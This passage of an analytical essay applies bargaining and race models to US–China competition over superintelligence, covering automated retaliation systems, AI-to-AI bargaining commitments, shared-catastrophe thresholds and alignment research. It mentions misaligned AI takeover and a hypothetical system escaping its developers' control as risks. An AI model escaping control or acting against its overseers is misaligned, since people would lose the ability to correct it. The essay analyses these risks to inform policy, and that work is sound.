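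Two such systems could also react to each other. Suppose A's system responds to a false alarm by imposing 1 unit of damage, and B's system mistakes this for an unprovoked attack. If each system keeps responding with half the damage it has just suffered, the total damage approaches 2 units. If each responds with nine tenths, the total approaches 10, and if each responds in full, the exchange continues until someone stops it. Letting people stop the exchange would make the systems safer, but a rival that expected them to do so might not take the threat seriously.

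Forethought's main concern is verification. One power may be unable to reliably check that the other's AI system does what its owner claims. Perimeter failed to deter because it was secret, but even a publicly announced AI system could fail for a similar reason if outsiders could not tell whether its owner had kept a way to switch it off. The system would also have to be aligned, because a misaligned one would control weapons that its owner had deliberately given up the ability to take back.

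### Commitments made without knowledge of each other

Commitments that conflict can lead to disaster even if everyone believes them. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, has two phases. In the first, each AI system can commit to limits on how it will bargain, possibly without knowing what the other has committed to. The second begins once each system knows exactly which bargaining procedure the other has committed to. The systems then report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails, which could range from leaving the disputed resource alone to starting a conflict.

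Nash's 1953 theory also combined threats with a division, but in his theory each party chose its best threat given what the other could do. DiGiovanni does not assume that AI systems will reach such a balance, because they may misjudge each other's commitments until it is too late to change them. The model also leaves out bluffing and private information, the obstacles that Fearon emphasised. Bargaining can fail even when both sides know that both commitments are genuine, much as Kahn's two lists of forbidden acts would have clashed. The model is qualitative and gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

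The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that neither intelligence nor alignment guarantees that AI systems will avoid such an obvious waste. The American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, even though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe. AI systems could follow different but equally reasonable ideas of a fair division, and refuse anything less to avoid being exploited.

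The earlier example in which A dreaded ruin more than B did shows how this could happen. Nash's solution gave B 0.80 of the future, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave A about 0.27. If each side's system is set to demand its own figure, the demands add up to about 1.07. Both systems are following a respected theory of bargaining, but the result is the race, which is worth −0.25 to A and 0.35 to B. If both systems were also committed to ruining both sides whenever talks failed, the result would be −2 for A and 0 for B.

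The systems could try to agree on a single rule, but every rule favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule as well. They might also disagree about facts, such as whether one system's threat is serious or a bluff. According to the article, advanced systems might reason their way to principles that both could accept, but there is no guarantee that training would produce systems inclined to do so. DiGiovanni also suggests that a system could make an initial demand and separately commit to renegotiating under certain conditions. If both systems were built to renegotiate, a mismatch of 0.07 would not have to end in conflict.

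According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's article, human developers are better placed than their AI systems to prevent such clashes. Developers know less about which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to argue over, and they could train their systems in compatible ways. In a close race, however, each developer may have to decide how its system will bargain before seeing what its rival has chosen.

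## Does a shared catastrophe restrain a race?

Two governments without an agreement may both know that a race could ruin them. Formal models differ on whether that knowledge slows them down. In some, a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, while in others it changes nothing or even speeds up the race. Much of the difference comes from whether the model assumes that one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely when the other side keeps racing.

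### The original model

Most of these models derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0, if it doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

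On this scale, losing is never worse than disaster. Making the disaster worse has the same effect as reducing enmity, because who wins then matters less by comparison. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own skill or the other's, and skill varies between 0 and 0.5. If disaster is no worse than losing, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75 per cent risk of disaster. If disaster is as far below losing as winning is above it, they choose 0.5. Once disaster is three times as far below losing as winning is above it, they take no risks. The teams hold back because a team that skimps on safety and wins is more likely to cause the disaster.

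### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Three quantities matter most:

- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, which is nothing if W is 1.
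- s is the probability that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Racing also improves a state's odds of winning, most of all when luck, or noise, plays a small part. If two equally capable states compete with the noise set at 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

The model has four cases. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the state in front pauses and the one behind races.

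If the states are equally capable and W is 1, a mutual pause gives each an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above that range, a state does better to pause whatever its rival does.

These figures change when one state has a lead. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, it will pause once C reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because pausing would remove most of its small chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from the laboratory. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, although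 the risk fell only on the person who took it.

The model's weak point is its definition of "pause". A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and would do so safely. Its pause therefore lowers the total risk from 15 per cent to about 12. A real moratorium would stop development, so the racing state would be sure to win and the risk would stay at 15 per cent. If the model defined a pause this way, a mutual pause would be stable only when C is above about 2.3, and no catastrophe, however bad, would make a state pause while its rival races.

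Roussel and colleagues do not claim that governments have reached any of these thresholds. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, they write that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

### Once one country accelerates

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of still being first. By accelerating alone, a country therefore gains

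(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize),

and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

For example, suppose the prizes are 100 and 20 and x is 0.3. A country then gains 16 by accelerating alone. A shared cost of 10 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 40 makes mutual restraint stable.

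But a country that expects its rival to accelerate can expect a payoff of 44 − c if it holds back and 60 − c if it accelerates too. It gains 16 by accelerating, however large c is, because it bears the shared cost either way. The catastrophe can therefore deter a country from accelerating first, but not from following its rival.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same structure. A 10 per cent risk of ruin is enough to make mutual restraint stable if ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a 1 per cent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Racing by both sides also remains stable at any risk short of certainty. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

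All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if it did. In the example, if the second country's acceleration raised the shared cost by more than 16, each country would do better to hold back regardless of what its rival did. That is plausible if either country could lose control of its own system, because a second reckless project would add another chance of disaster. It is less plausible if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, because the second project could then no longer cause a disaster.

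Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI in each. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 10, so accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least about 0.7 more per round by keeping the steady pace than by accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint that holds while AGI is distant may therefore break down as AGI gets close, even if the danger hasn't changed.

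### Why the damage can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion. Two states are ready to deploy AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and if it is not, each state suffers damage D. The winner takes everything. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I.
2. If its rival deploys first, the state wins nothing but faces the same risk of ruin, so it can expect −(1 − π)D.
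3. The difference between these payoffs is πV − I. The damage appears in both, so it cancels.
4. The state therefore prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the size of D.

Suppose that π is 0.9, I is 9 and D is 900. A state that fears being second will deploy once V exceeds 10. If it considered only whether deployment was worth the risk, it would wait until V exceeded 110. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 50, for example, going first is worth −54 and going second is worth −90, so each state tries to deploy first even though it expects a loss.

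If the damage doubles, the upper limit of the suicide region rises from 110 to 210 while the lower limit stays at 10. The region widens because deployment is a bad bet over a larger range, not because the states are more willing to deploy.

States become keener to go first if each thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85 per cent chance. With D at 900, going first reduces its expected damage by 45 units, five times the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the AI were worth nothing. A state that thought its rival's AI was safer by the same margin would wait until the AI's value, V, was about 64.

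Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike usually keeps the peace, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D. The damage therefore no longer cancels out when comparing striking with waiting, and with the same figures the state would strike only if the prize exceeded 110.

The result therefore depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan compares going first with going second, but leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys for now. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to both, and that the rival deploys with probability h if the state waits. When V is 50, waiting is worth −90h and going first is worth −54, so waiting is better if h is below 60 per cent. If the damage doubles, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore restrains a state unless the state is certain that its rival will deploy. Tan replies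 that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

In the RAND model, if an AI accident persuaded both governments that D was larger than they had thought, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where mutual restraint is stable. In Tan's model, the same accident would change nothing by itself, and it would speed up the race if each government trusted only its own safety work.

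### The most reckless competitor

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models rivals who each choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but loosening them past an unknown point destroys everyone. The loosest restrictions any rival chooses determine the risk for all of them.

A state that is more careful than its rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its rules to match. A state that relaxed its rules further than its rival would raise the risk for everyone, including itself, and that danger restrains it. All rivals therefore choose the same level of caution, and the state that cares most about winning determines which levels can last, whatever the more cautious states prefer.

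Polborn's formula gives the lowest risk that can last when the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The table assumes that, for every rival, the gap between losing and ruin is ten times the gap between winning and losing. A state whose technology is 10 per cent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time in the middle column and 95 per cent of the time in the right-hand column.

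| Number of rivals | Strength matters moderately | Strength is nearly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, two states that fear ruin far more than they want to win still accept a 42 per cent chance of ruin, whereas a lone developer would take no risk. If one of two rivals comes to value victory at half the gap between losing and ruin, instead of a tenth of it, the lowest risk in the middle column rises from 6.7 to 23 per cent, even if the other rival does not change. These figures are also the best cases, because maximum recklessness by everyone is always a stable outcome too.

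Two is the worst number of rivals here because in a larger field a small increase in strength is less likely to bring victory but adds the same risk of ruin. Armstrong and colleagues usually find that more teams make disaster more likely. With maximum enmity, skill varying between 0 and 1, and teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Only the winner's safety counts in their model. A team in a large field probably won't win, so its carelessness will probably do no harm, and it has less reason to be careful.

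Polborn's result depends on every project sharing the same unknown danger point, which makes ten equally reckless projects no more dangerous than one. If each project instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two would create a risk of about 10 per cent and ten a risk of about 40 per cent. Extra rivals would then add danger, and a cautious state would make everyone safer by holding back, even if no other state did.

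### What a binding deal adds

A state acting alone is restrained by the danger that its own choice adds. A binding deal can remove all the danger that the parties would create together, so its value depends on that total. The risk of a shared catastrophe may therefore make an agreement much more valuable even if the risk doesn't change what either state does alone.

In Tan's model, greater shared damage makes an enforceable agreement not to deploy more valuable, but does not stop a state acting alone from deploying. With V at 50 and the damage, D, at 900, the state that deploys first can expect −54 and the other −90, a combined loss of 144. An enforceable agreement would leave both at 0. If the damage doubles, the agreement would prevent a combined loss of 324, but each state acting alone would still deploy once V exceeded 10. Tan considers voluntary pause agreements unlikely to work because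 they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection to unenforceable promises, but an enforceable agreement removes the option of deploying first.

Many real agreements would lie in between, with each side fairly confident that the other will comply. In the example from the RAND model, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the probability of its rival holding back is above 16/c. It has to be 80 per cent sure if the shared cost is 20, 40 per cent sure if the cost is 40, and 10 per cent sure if the cost is 160. If the cost is below 16, no amount of trust is enough. A higher shared cost thus reduces how much trust an agreement needs, although two countries that each expect the other to race will still race.

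Recent models of competing firms fit this pattern. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed over time. A greater hazard favours slowing down, but both firms racing can still be an equilibrium. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably observe each other, they end up in a war of attrition.

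### Making it less valuable to come first

One of Tan's two proposals for closing the suicide region is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys. This liability does not cancel out, because the other state never faces it. In the example, a state would deploy only when V exceeded 110 if the liability were D, and only when V exceeded 210 if it were 2D. At 210, the AI's value justifies the risk to both states together.

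Nobody could collect a fine after an extinction. Tan would therefore have the developer post collateral in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that nobody could post 2D, twice the cost of global ruin. But that figure assumes the developer pays only if its AI proves unsafe. A certain loss of 180 units would deter it as much as a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,800. The harder problem is finding a custodian that could keep a superpower's money against its will.

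The other remedy is to share the prize. If the second state receives a share S of the AI's value, going first is worthwhile only when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). In the example, a share of 30 per cent raises the threshold from 10 to only 25, and a share of 40 per cent raises it to 50. The suicide region disappears at about 48 per cent, where the threshold reaches 210. With an even split, no state gains anything by going first. The share needed to eliminate the region gets closer to one half as the expected damage grows, so the most dangerous races need an almost equal division.

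Sharing also helps in the more hopeful models. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause becomes stable when the loss from ruin reaches 0.8 times the value of a safe win, instead of 1.6 times. In the RAND example, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 4 when the prizes change from 100 and 20 to 70 and 50. But sharing does not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a developer does to others, and the contest for the prize. Sharing addresses the contest, and liability the harm to others, but neither makes a government more patient.

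Prize-sharing has a commitment problem, because Tan's treaty would redistribute the gains only after AGI had succeeded. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which sharing starts earlier. The leader shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of one area of technology. Because neither side has won yet, each can respond to a breach by withdrawing its own concession.

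## Do the parties believe in the same danger?

Governments bargain according to how much danger they believe they face. If a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in ruin but a government puts the chance at 2 per cent, it will hold out for the terms it would want if the chance really were 2 per cent. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the risk they perceive, although their own model gives both states the same objective figure for how bad ruin would be.

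### The price of being the worried side

Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning a race that avoids ruin, and both consider ruin no worse than losing. A puts the chance of ruin at 40 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent. Without a deal, they expect:

- A: 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30
- B: 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49

That leaves a surplus of 0.21, so Nash's solution gives A about 0.40 of the future and B about 0.60. If they had agreed on any level of danger, they would have split the future equally. The gap widens if ruin is worse than losing. If both think losing is halfway between ruin and winning, A gets only about 0.21.

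This calculation does not include the true danger. If A is right, a race is actually worth only 0.30 to B as well, and B gets its larger share because it is mistaken about the danger.

A could get half by convincing B that A, like B, puts the danger at 2 per cent, so A can gain by claiming to doubt the danger. This is also more respectable than pretending not to mind extinction, since a government can dispute a forecast without sounding callous. But if both sides say the danger is 2 per cent, only shares between 0.49 and 0.51 look acceptable to both. If each also thought it had a 52 per cent chance of winning, no division would look acceptable to both.

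The other way for A to get half is to persuade B that the danger really is 40 per cent. A would gain just as much from this if the danger were imaginary, so B has a reason to distrust A's warnings. B may even prefer not to investigate the danger, because as long as a deal is certain, learning that A is right would only reduce B's share. If the talks might fail, though, B's ignorance could lead it into a race that it would have conceded a lot to avoid.

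Disagreement also matters when there is no bargain and each state decides for itself whether to race. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work, but their thresholds for two equally capable states suggest what would happen. Suppose A thinks ruin would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, and B thinks it would be only equally bad. B races, because its estimate is below the 1.6 needed to make a mutual pause attractive. A then races too, because its estimate is below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone. If A's estimate were ten, A would pause while B raced.

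### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. They can't both be right. Without danger, they would together demand 1.5 times the available resources. If both accept that a race has a probability q of ending in ruin, and ruin is no worse than losing, they can settle only if

(1 − q)(0.8 + 0.7) ≤ 1,

so q must be at least one third. At exactly one third, the only acceptable division gives A 0.53 and B 0.47. At 40 per cent, there is a surplus of 0.10.

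They need less danger if they think ruin is worse than losing by an amount K, as in the earlier model.

| Extra harm of ruin (K) | Danger that both sides must accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 2% |

If only one side sees a danger, it has to rate that danger high before any division can satisfy both. When K is 0, B would have to put the danger at 71 per cent if A sees none, and A would have to put it at about 63 per cent if B sees none.

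A government that learned how confident its rival was would have reason to lower its own estimate, but Fearon found little sign that leaders do this.

Both countries show signs of this optimism. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new AI models, explaining that the United States was "leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Before the September summit in Washington, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Public boasts are poor evidence of what leaders privately expect, but if both governments believe their own, they have the problem shown in the table.

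### What researchers and the public believe

The best-known survey of AI researchers appeared in a journal in 2025, but its organisers collected the answers in 2023. Roussel and colleagues cite its finding that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. They put the median estimate for human extinction at around 5 per cent. If both governments in the second example accepted 5 per cent, K would have to be at least 4.25 for them to settle. At 10 per cent, K would have to be at least 1.75.

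These comparisons are rough because the researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, and a reckless race would presumably be more dangerous. Their answers also predate several generations of AI systems, and some people who work on the newest ones are very worried. In September 2026 a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10 per cent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The spread of expert opinion may matter as much as its midpoint, because a government can find a qualified person to support almost any figure that suits it.

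Many Americans are uneasy about AI, but it is less clear that they fear ruin. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2026 poll cited by Ferguson, 76 per cent wanted regulation and two thirds, including 60 per cent of Trump voters, were concerned about the speed of AI development. But Ferguson connects much of this discontent with jobs, data centres and harm to children, none of which would ruin both countries.

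Chinese opinion of AI appears to be much more favourable than American opinion. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Someone can like today's products and still fear superintelligence, so the survey is only weak evidence of how the two publics see that danger.

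### What Washington and Beijing say

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September 2026, according to ABC News, he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins". At the Washington summit later that month, President Xi said AI development must always remain under human control. The two leaders repeated these positions in Shenzhen in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

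Xi's words could reflect a fear of runaway AI, but they could also reflect a government's ordinary wish to control a powerful technology. Neither Xi nor Trump has publicly indicated how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Trump's dismissals of the danger are hard to interpret, both because seeming unworried helps a government bargain and because he was probably speaking mostly to Americans rather than to China.

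The agreements between the two countries concern safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, besides the understanding on military AI decisions, the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails in Shenzhen and discussed superintelligence without defining it. But the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before they met. The governments were discussing how to avoid accidents while still competing for the resources that could decide which country wins.

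Governments can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. After an earlier summit in Beijing in May, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their official accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The same could easily be true of "guardrails" and "human control".

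Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that governments increasingly believe in the danger. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Since then, the trend has looked less steady. Ferguson notes that the American institute has dropped the word "safety" from its name and has a budget of just $10 million, and that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator. But the American-Chinese talks planned for September 2026, the first on AI under the Trump administration, were to cover the risks of the most advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

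### The accord, the Paris Call, the UN appeal and OpenAI's limits

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accept four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They signed after a run of safety failures, so the accord is good evidence that they and the White House took accidents seriously, but weak evidence that they believe in shared ruin, because a company might accept audits to avoid lawsuits or stricter laws. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. The accord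 covers only safety measures, and China is not part of it.

The Paris Call of November 2026 comes closer to a statement of shared danger. Its signatories describe the risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global" and agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They do not say that a race could ruin everyone. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting systems down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. The signatories promised to cooperate on safety, but not on dividing power or resources. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the call is little evidence of what the two main rivals believe.

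Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Guterres clearly thinks the risks need a common response, but his appeal doesn't show that the governments he addressed agree. His appeal too is about managing risk, though independent oversight would take some control away from the states that accepted it.

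The clearest expression of belief in shared ruin came from a company, OpenAI. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The paper proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also warned that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

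Altman and Brockman's statement shows how bad they think losing control would be, but not how likely they think it is, and a bargain depends on both. Their proposal is a safety measure, but a limit that bound everyone would also restrict how far a winner could pull ahead. This could reduce the prize for coming first, but it would not settle how to share what remained.

### Why warnings sound like tactics

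Beijing hears American warnings about AI while facing American restrictions on chips. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk for the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether such people feared AI or China. American officials are suspicious too. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue with China but said it must not drift towards "global governance", as Stan reports, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". People who see calls for safety as a bid for control will not learn much about the danger from those calls.

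A self-serving warning should do little to persuade the other party. Suppose B thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a race would end in ruin. B expects A to warn of disaster with a probability of 90 per cent if a race would end in ruin and 80 per cent if it wouldn't. A's warning then raises B's estimate to only about 2.2 per cent. A test result that was ten times as likely if the danger were real as if it weren't would raise it to about 17 per cent. In the first example, the rise to 17 per cent would increase the surplus from 0.21 to 0.28, and A's share of the future from 0.40 to 0.44.

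Joint evaluations could produce evidence of this kind. The two governments could agree on a test and each run it on its own systems, so that neither had to take the other's word for the result. The test would have to reveal dangerous behaviour without revealing military secrets or alerting the systems that they were being tested. Even a good test would probably not show exactly where the danger begins, and experiments suggest that people cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain.

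Actions that require a sacrifice are also more convincing than words. Amodei slowed Anthropic down. In the same month, Altman slowed OpenAI's development and said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. A company that only wanted to frighten its rivals would have had no reason to slow down itself, though an observer in Beijing might still suspect that the companies were protecting their reputations.

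Incidents may change minds fastest, as the White House accord suggests, but they bring beliefs together only if both sides draw the same lesson. If a Chinese system escaped its developers' control, American officials might blame Chinese carelessness and trust their own laboratories as much as before. In Tan's model, that would make the United States more eager to deploy first. The incident channel between the two countries could help if each side used it to explain what went wrong and whether the other's systems might have the same flaw. Berkowitz notes that it is still unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

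## Does progress on alignment weaken the case for a settlement?

So far the danger has been fixed and only beliefs about it have varied, but alignment research could reduce the danger itself. If researchers solved alignment completely, a race could no longer end in a takeover by misaligned AI. If that were the only danger and neither party minded gambling, the surplus from a settlement would fall to zero, and a party with an 80 per cent chance of winning would have no reason to accept less than 80 per cent of the future.

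Better alignment could also undermine a pause that no treaty enforces. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and equally capable states could sustain a mutual pause if ruin were at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe rose to 95 per cent and nothing else changed, the minimum ratio would be about 6.8.

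Both calculations assume that a state in a hurry gets the full benefit of the research. Often it would not.

### The gap matters more than the level

Let Sc be the chance of a safe outcome if the parties cooperate, and Sr the chance if they race. A settlement raises the chance from Sr to Sc, so its value depends on the gap between them. In the earlier model, the surplus is (Sc − Sr)(1 + 2K), where K is how much worse ruin is than losing the race.

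Suppose Sc starts at 0.6 and Sr at 0.5. The table compares two ways research could raise Sc to 0.9. If a race avoids ruin, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning it. K is 0, and A's share is a share of whatever survives.

| | Sc | Sr | Surplus | Shares for A that both sides prefer to racing | A's share under Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 67–83% | 75% |
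| Only careful developers benefit much | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 53–87% | 70% |
| Racing developers benefit almost as much | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 78–80% | 79% |

Cooperation is equally safe in the last two cases, but the surplus is fifteen times as large in one as in the other. The terms of the deal also differ. If A gains half the surplus from a deal, its share is ½ + (Sr/Sc)(p − ½), where p is A's chance of winning. As racing becomes nearly as safe as cooperating, Sr/Sc approaches 1 and A's share approaches p.

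The two parties may therefore hope for different kinds of research. After accounting for the remaining risk of catastrophe, A can expect 0.63 from a deal if the research helps only careful developers, and 0.71 if it also helps racing developers. B can expect 0.27 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

Progress on alignment can weaken the case for a settlement and still leave both parties better off. When Sr is 0.88, the race is so much safer that both parties do better without a deal than they would have done with one before the research.

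The gap between Sc and Sr can also be small because alignment is too hard. If Sc is 0.10 and Sr is 0.05, even developers who cooperate will probably lose control of what they build, and with K at 0 the surplus is only 0.05. Progress from this point could at first make a settlement more valuable, and only later make it less valuable. While alignment remains this hard, the most valuable agreement would be one not to build superintelligence at all.

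### Cheap safety and costly safety

How much a racing developer benefits from progress on alignment depends largely on how much speed or performance it must give up to make its AI safe. A new way of checking an AI's goals might cut the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent but take a year. Two states a month apart in a race would probably skip the check, while two that had agreed to wait could both use it. The discovery would then widen the gap in risk between racing and waiting by 30 percentage points. If engineers later shortened the check to a week, the racing states would use it too, and most of the gap would close.

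*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the effect of safety research that is open to everyone. In its illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies followed a common rule on how much computing power they devote to making AI more capable, this would take 69 months, leaving far more time for safety research. The table shows how the probability of catastrophe changes as safety research becomes more productive.

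| Productivity of safety research | Companies race | Common rule | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the baseline | 89.1% | 7.4% | 81.7 |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 5.8% | 69.2 |
| One and a half times the baseline | 59.1% | 4.3% | 54.8 |
| Twice the baseline | 44.0% | 3.5% | 40.5 |

Doubling the productivity of safety research narrows the gap but still leaves more than half of it, partly because the companies respond by racing harder. If they had kept to their original research effort, the doubling would have cut the risk to about 32 per cent instead of 44. Putting more computing power into safety has a similar effect. If every company devoted 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk would be 53.6 per cent in a race and 4.1 per cent under the common rule.

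These results depend on the assumed starting danger of 75 per cent. If it were 25 per cent, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8 per cent, so the gap would start at only 21 points.

The effect of alignment research also depends on whether it makes safety advance faster or makes it less dangerous to get ahead of safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady rate, and two firms run a risk only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of it. With the paper's illustrative profit figures and a constant hazard of 0.3 whenever AI is ahead, firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain restraint if it moves at half the top speed of AI development. At 80 per cent of top speed, restraint and racing are both stable, and at 90 per cent mutual racing is no longer stable. Firms then give up little by showing restraint, because they can advance at nearly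 full speed without any risk.

If the hazard falls to 0.05, however, restraint is not sustainable at any of these speeds, because a firm that expects little harm from getting ahead of safety research has little reason to wait for it.

### Safer technology and bolder deployment

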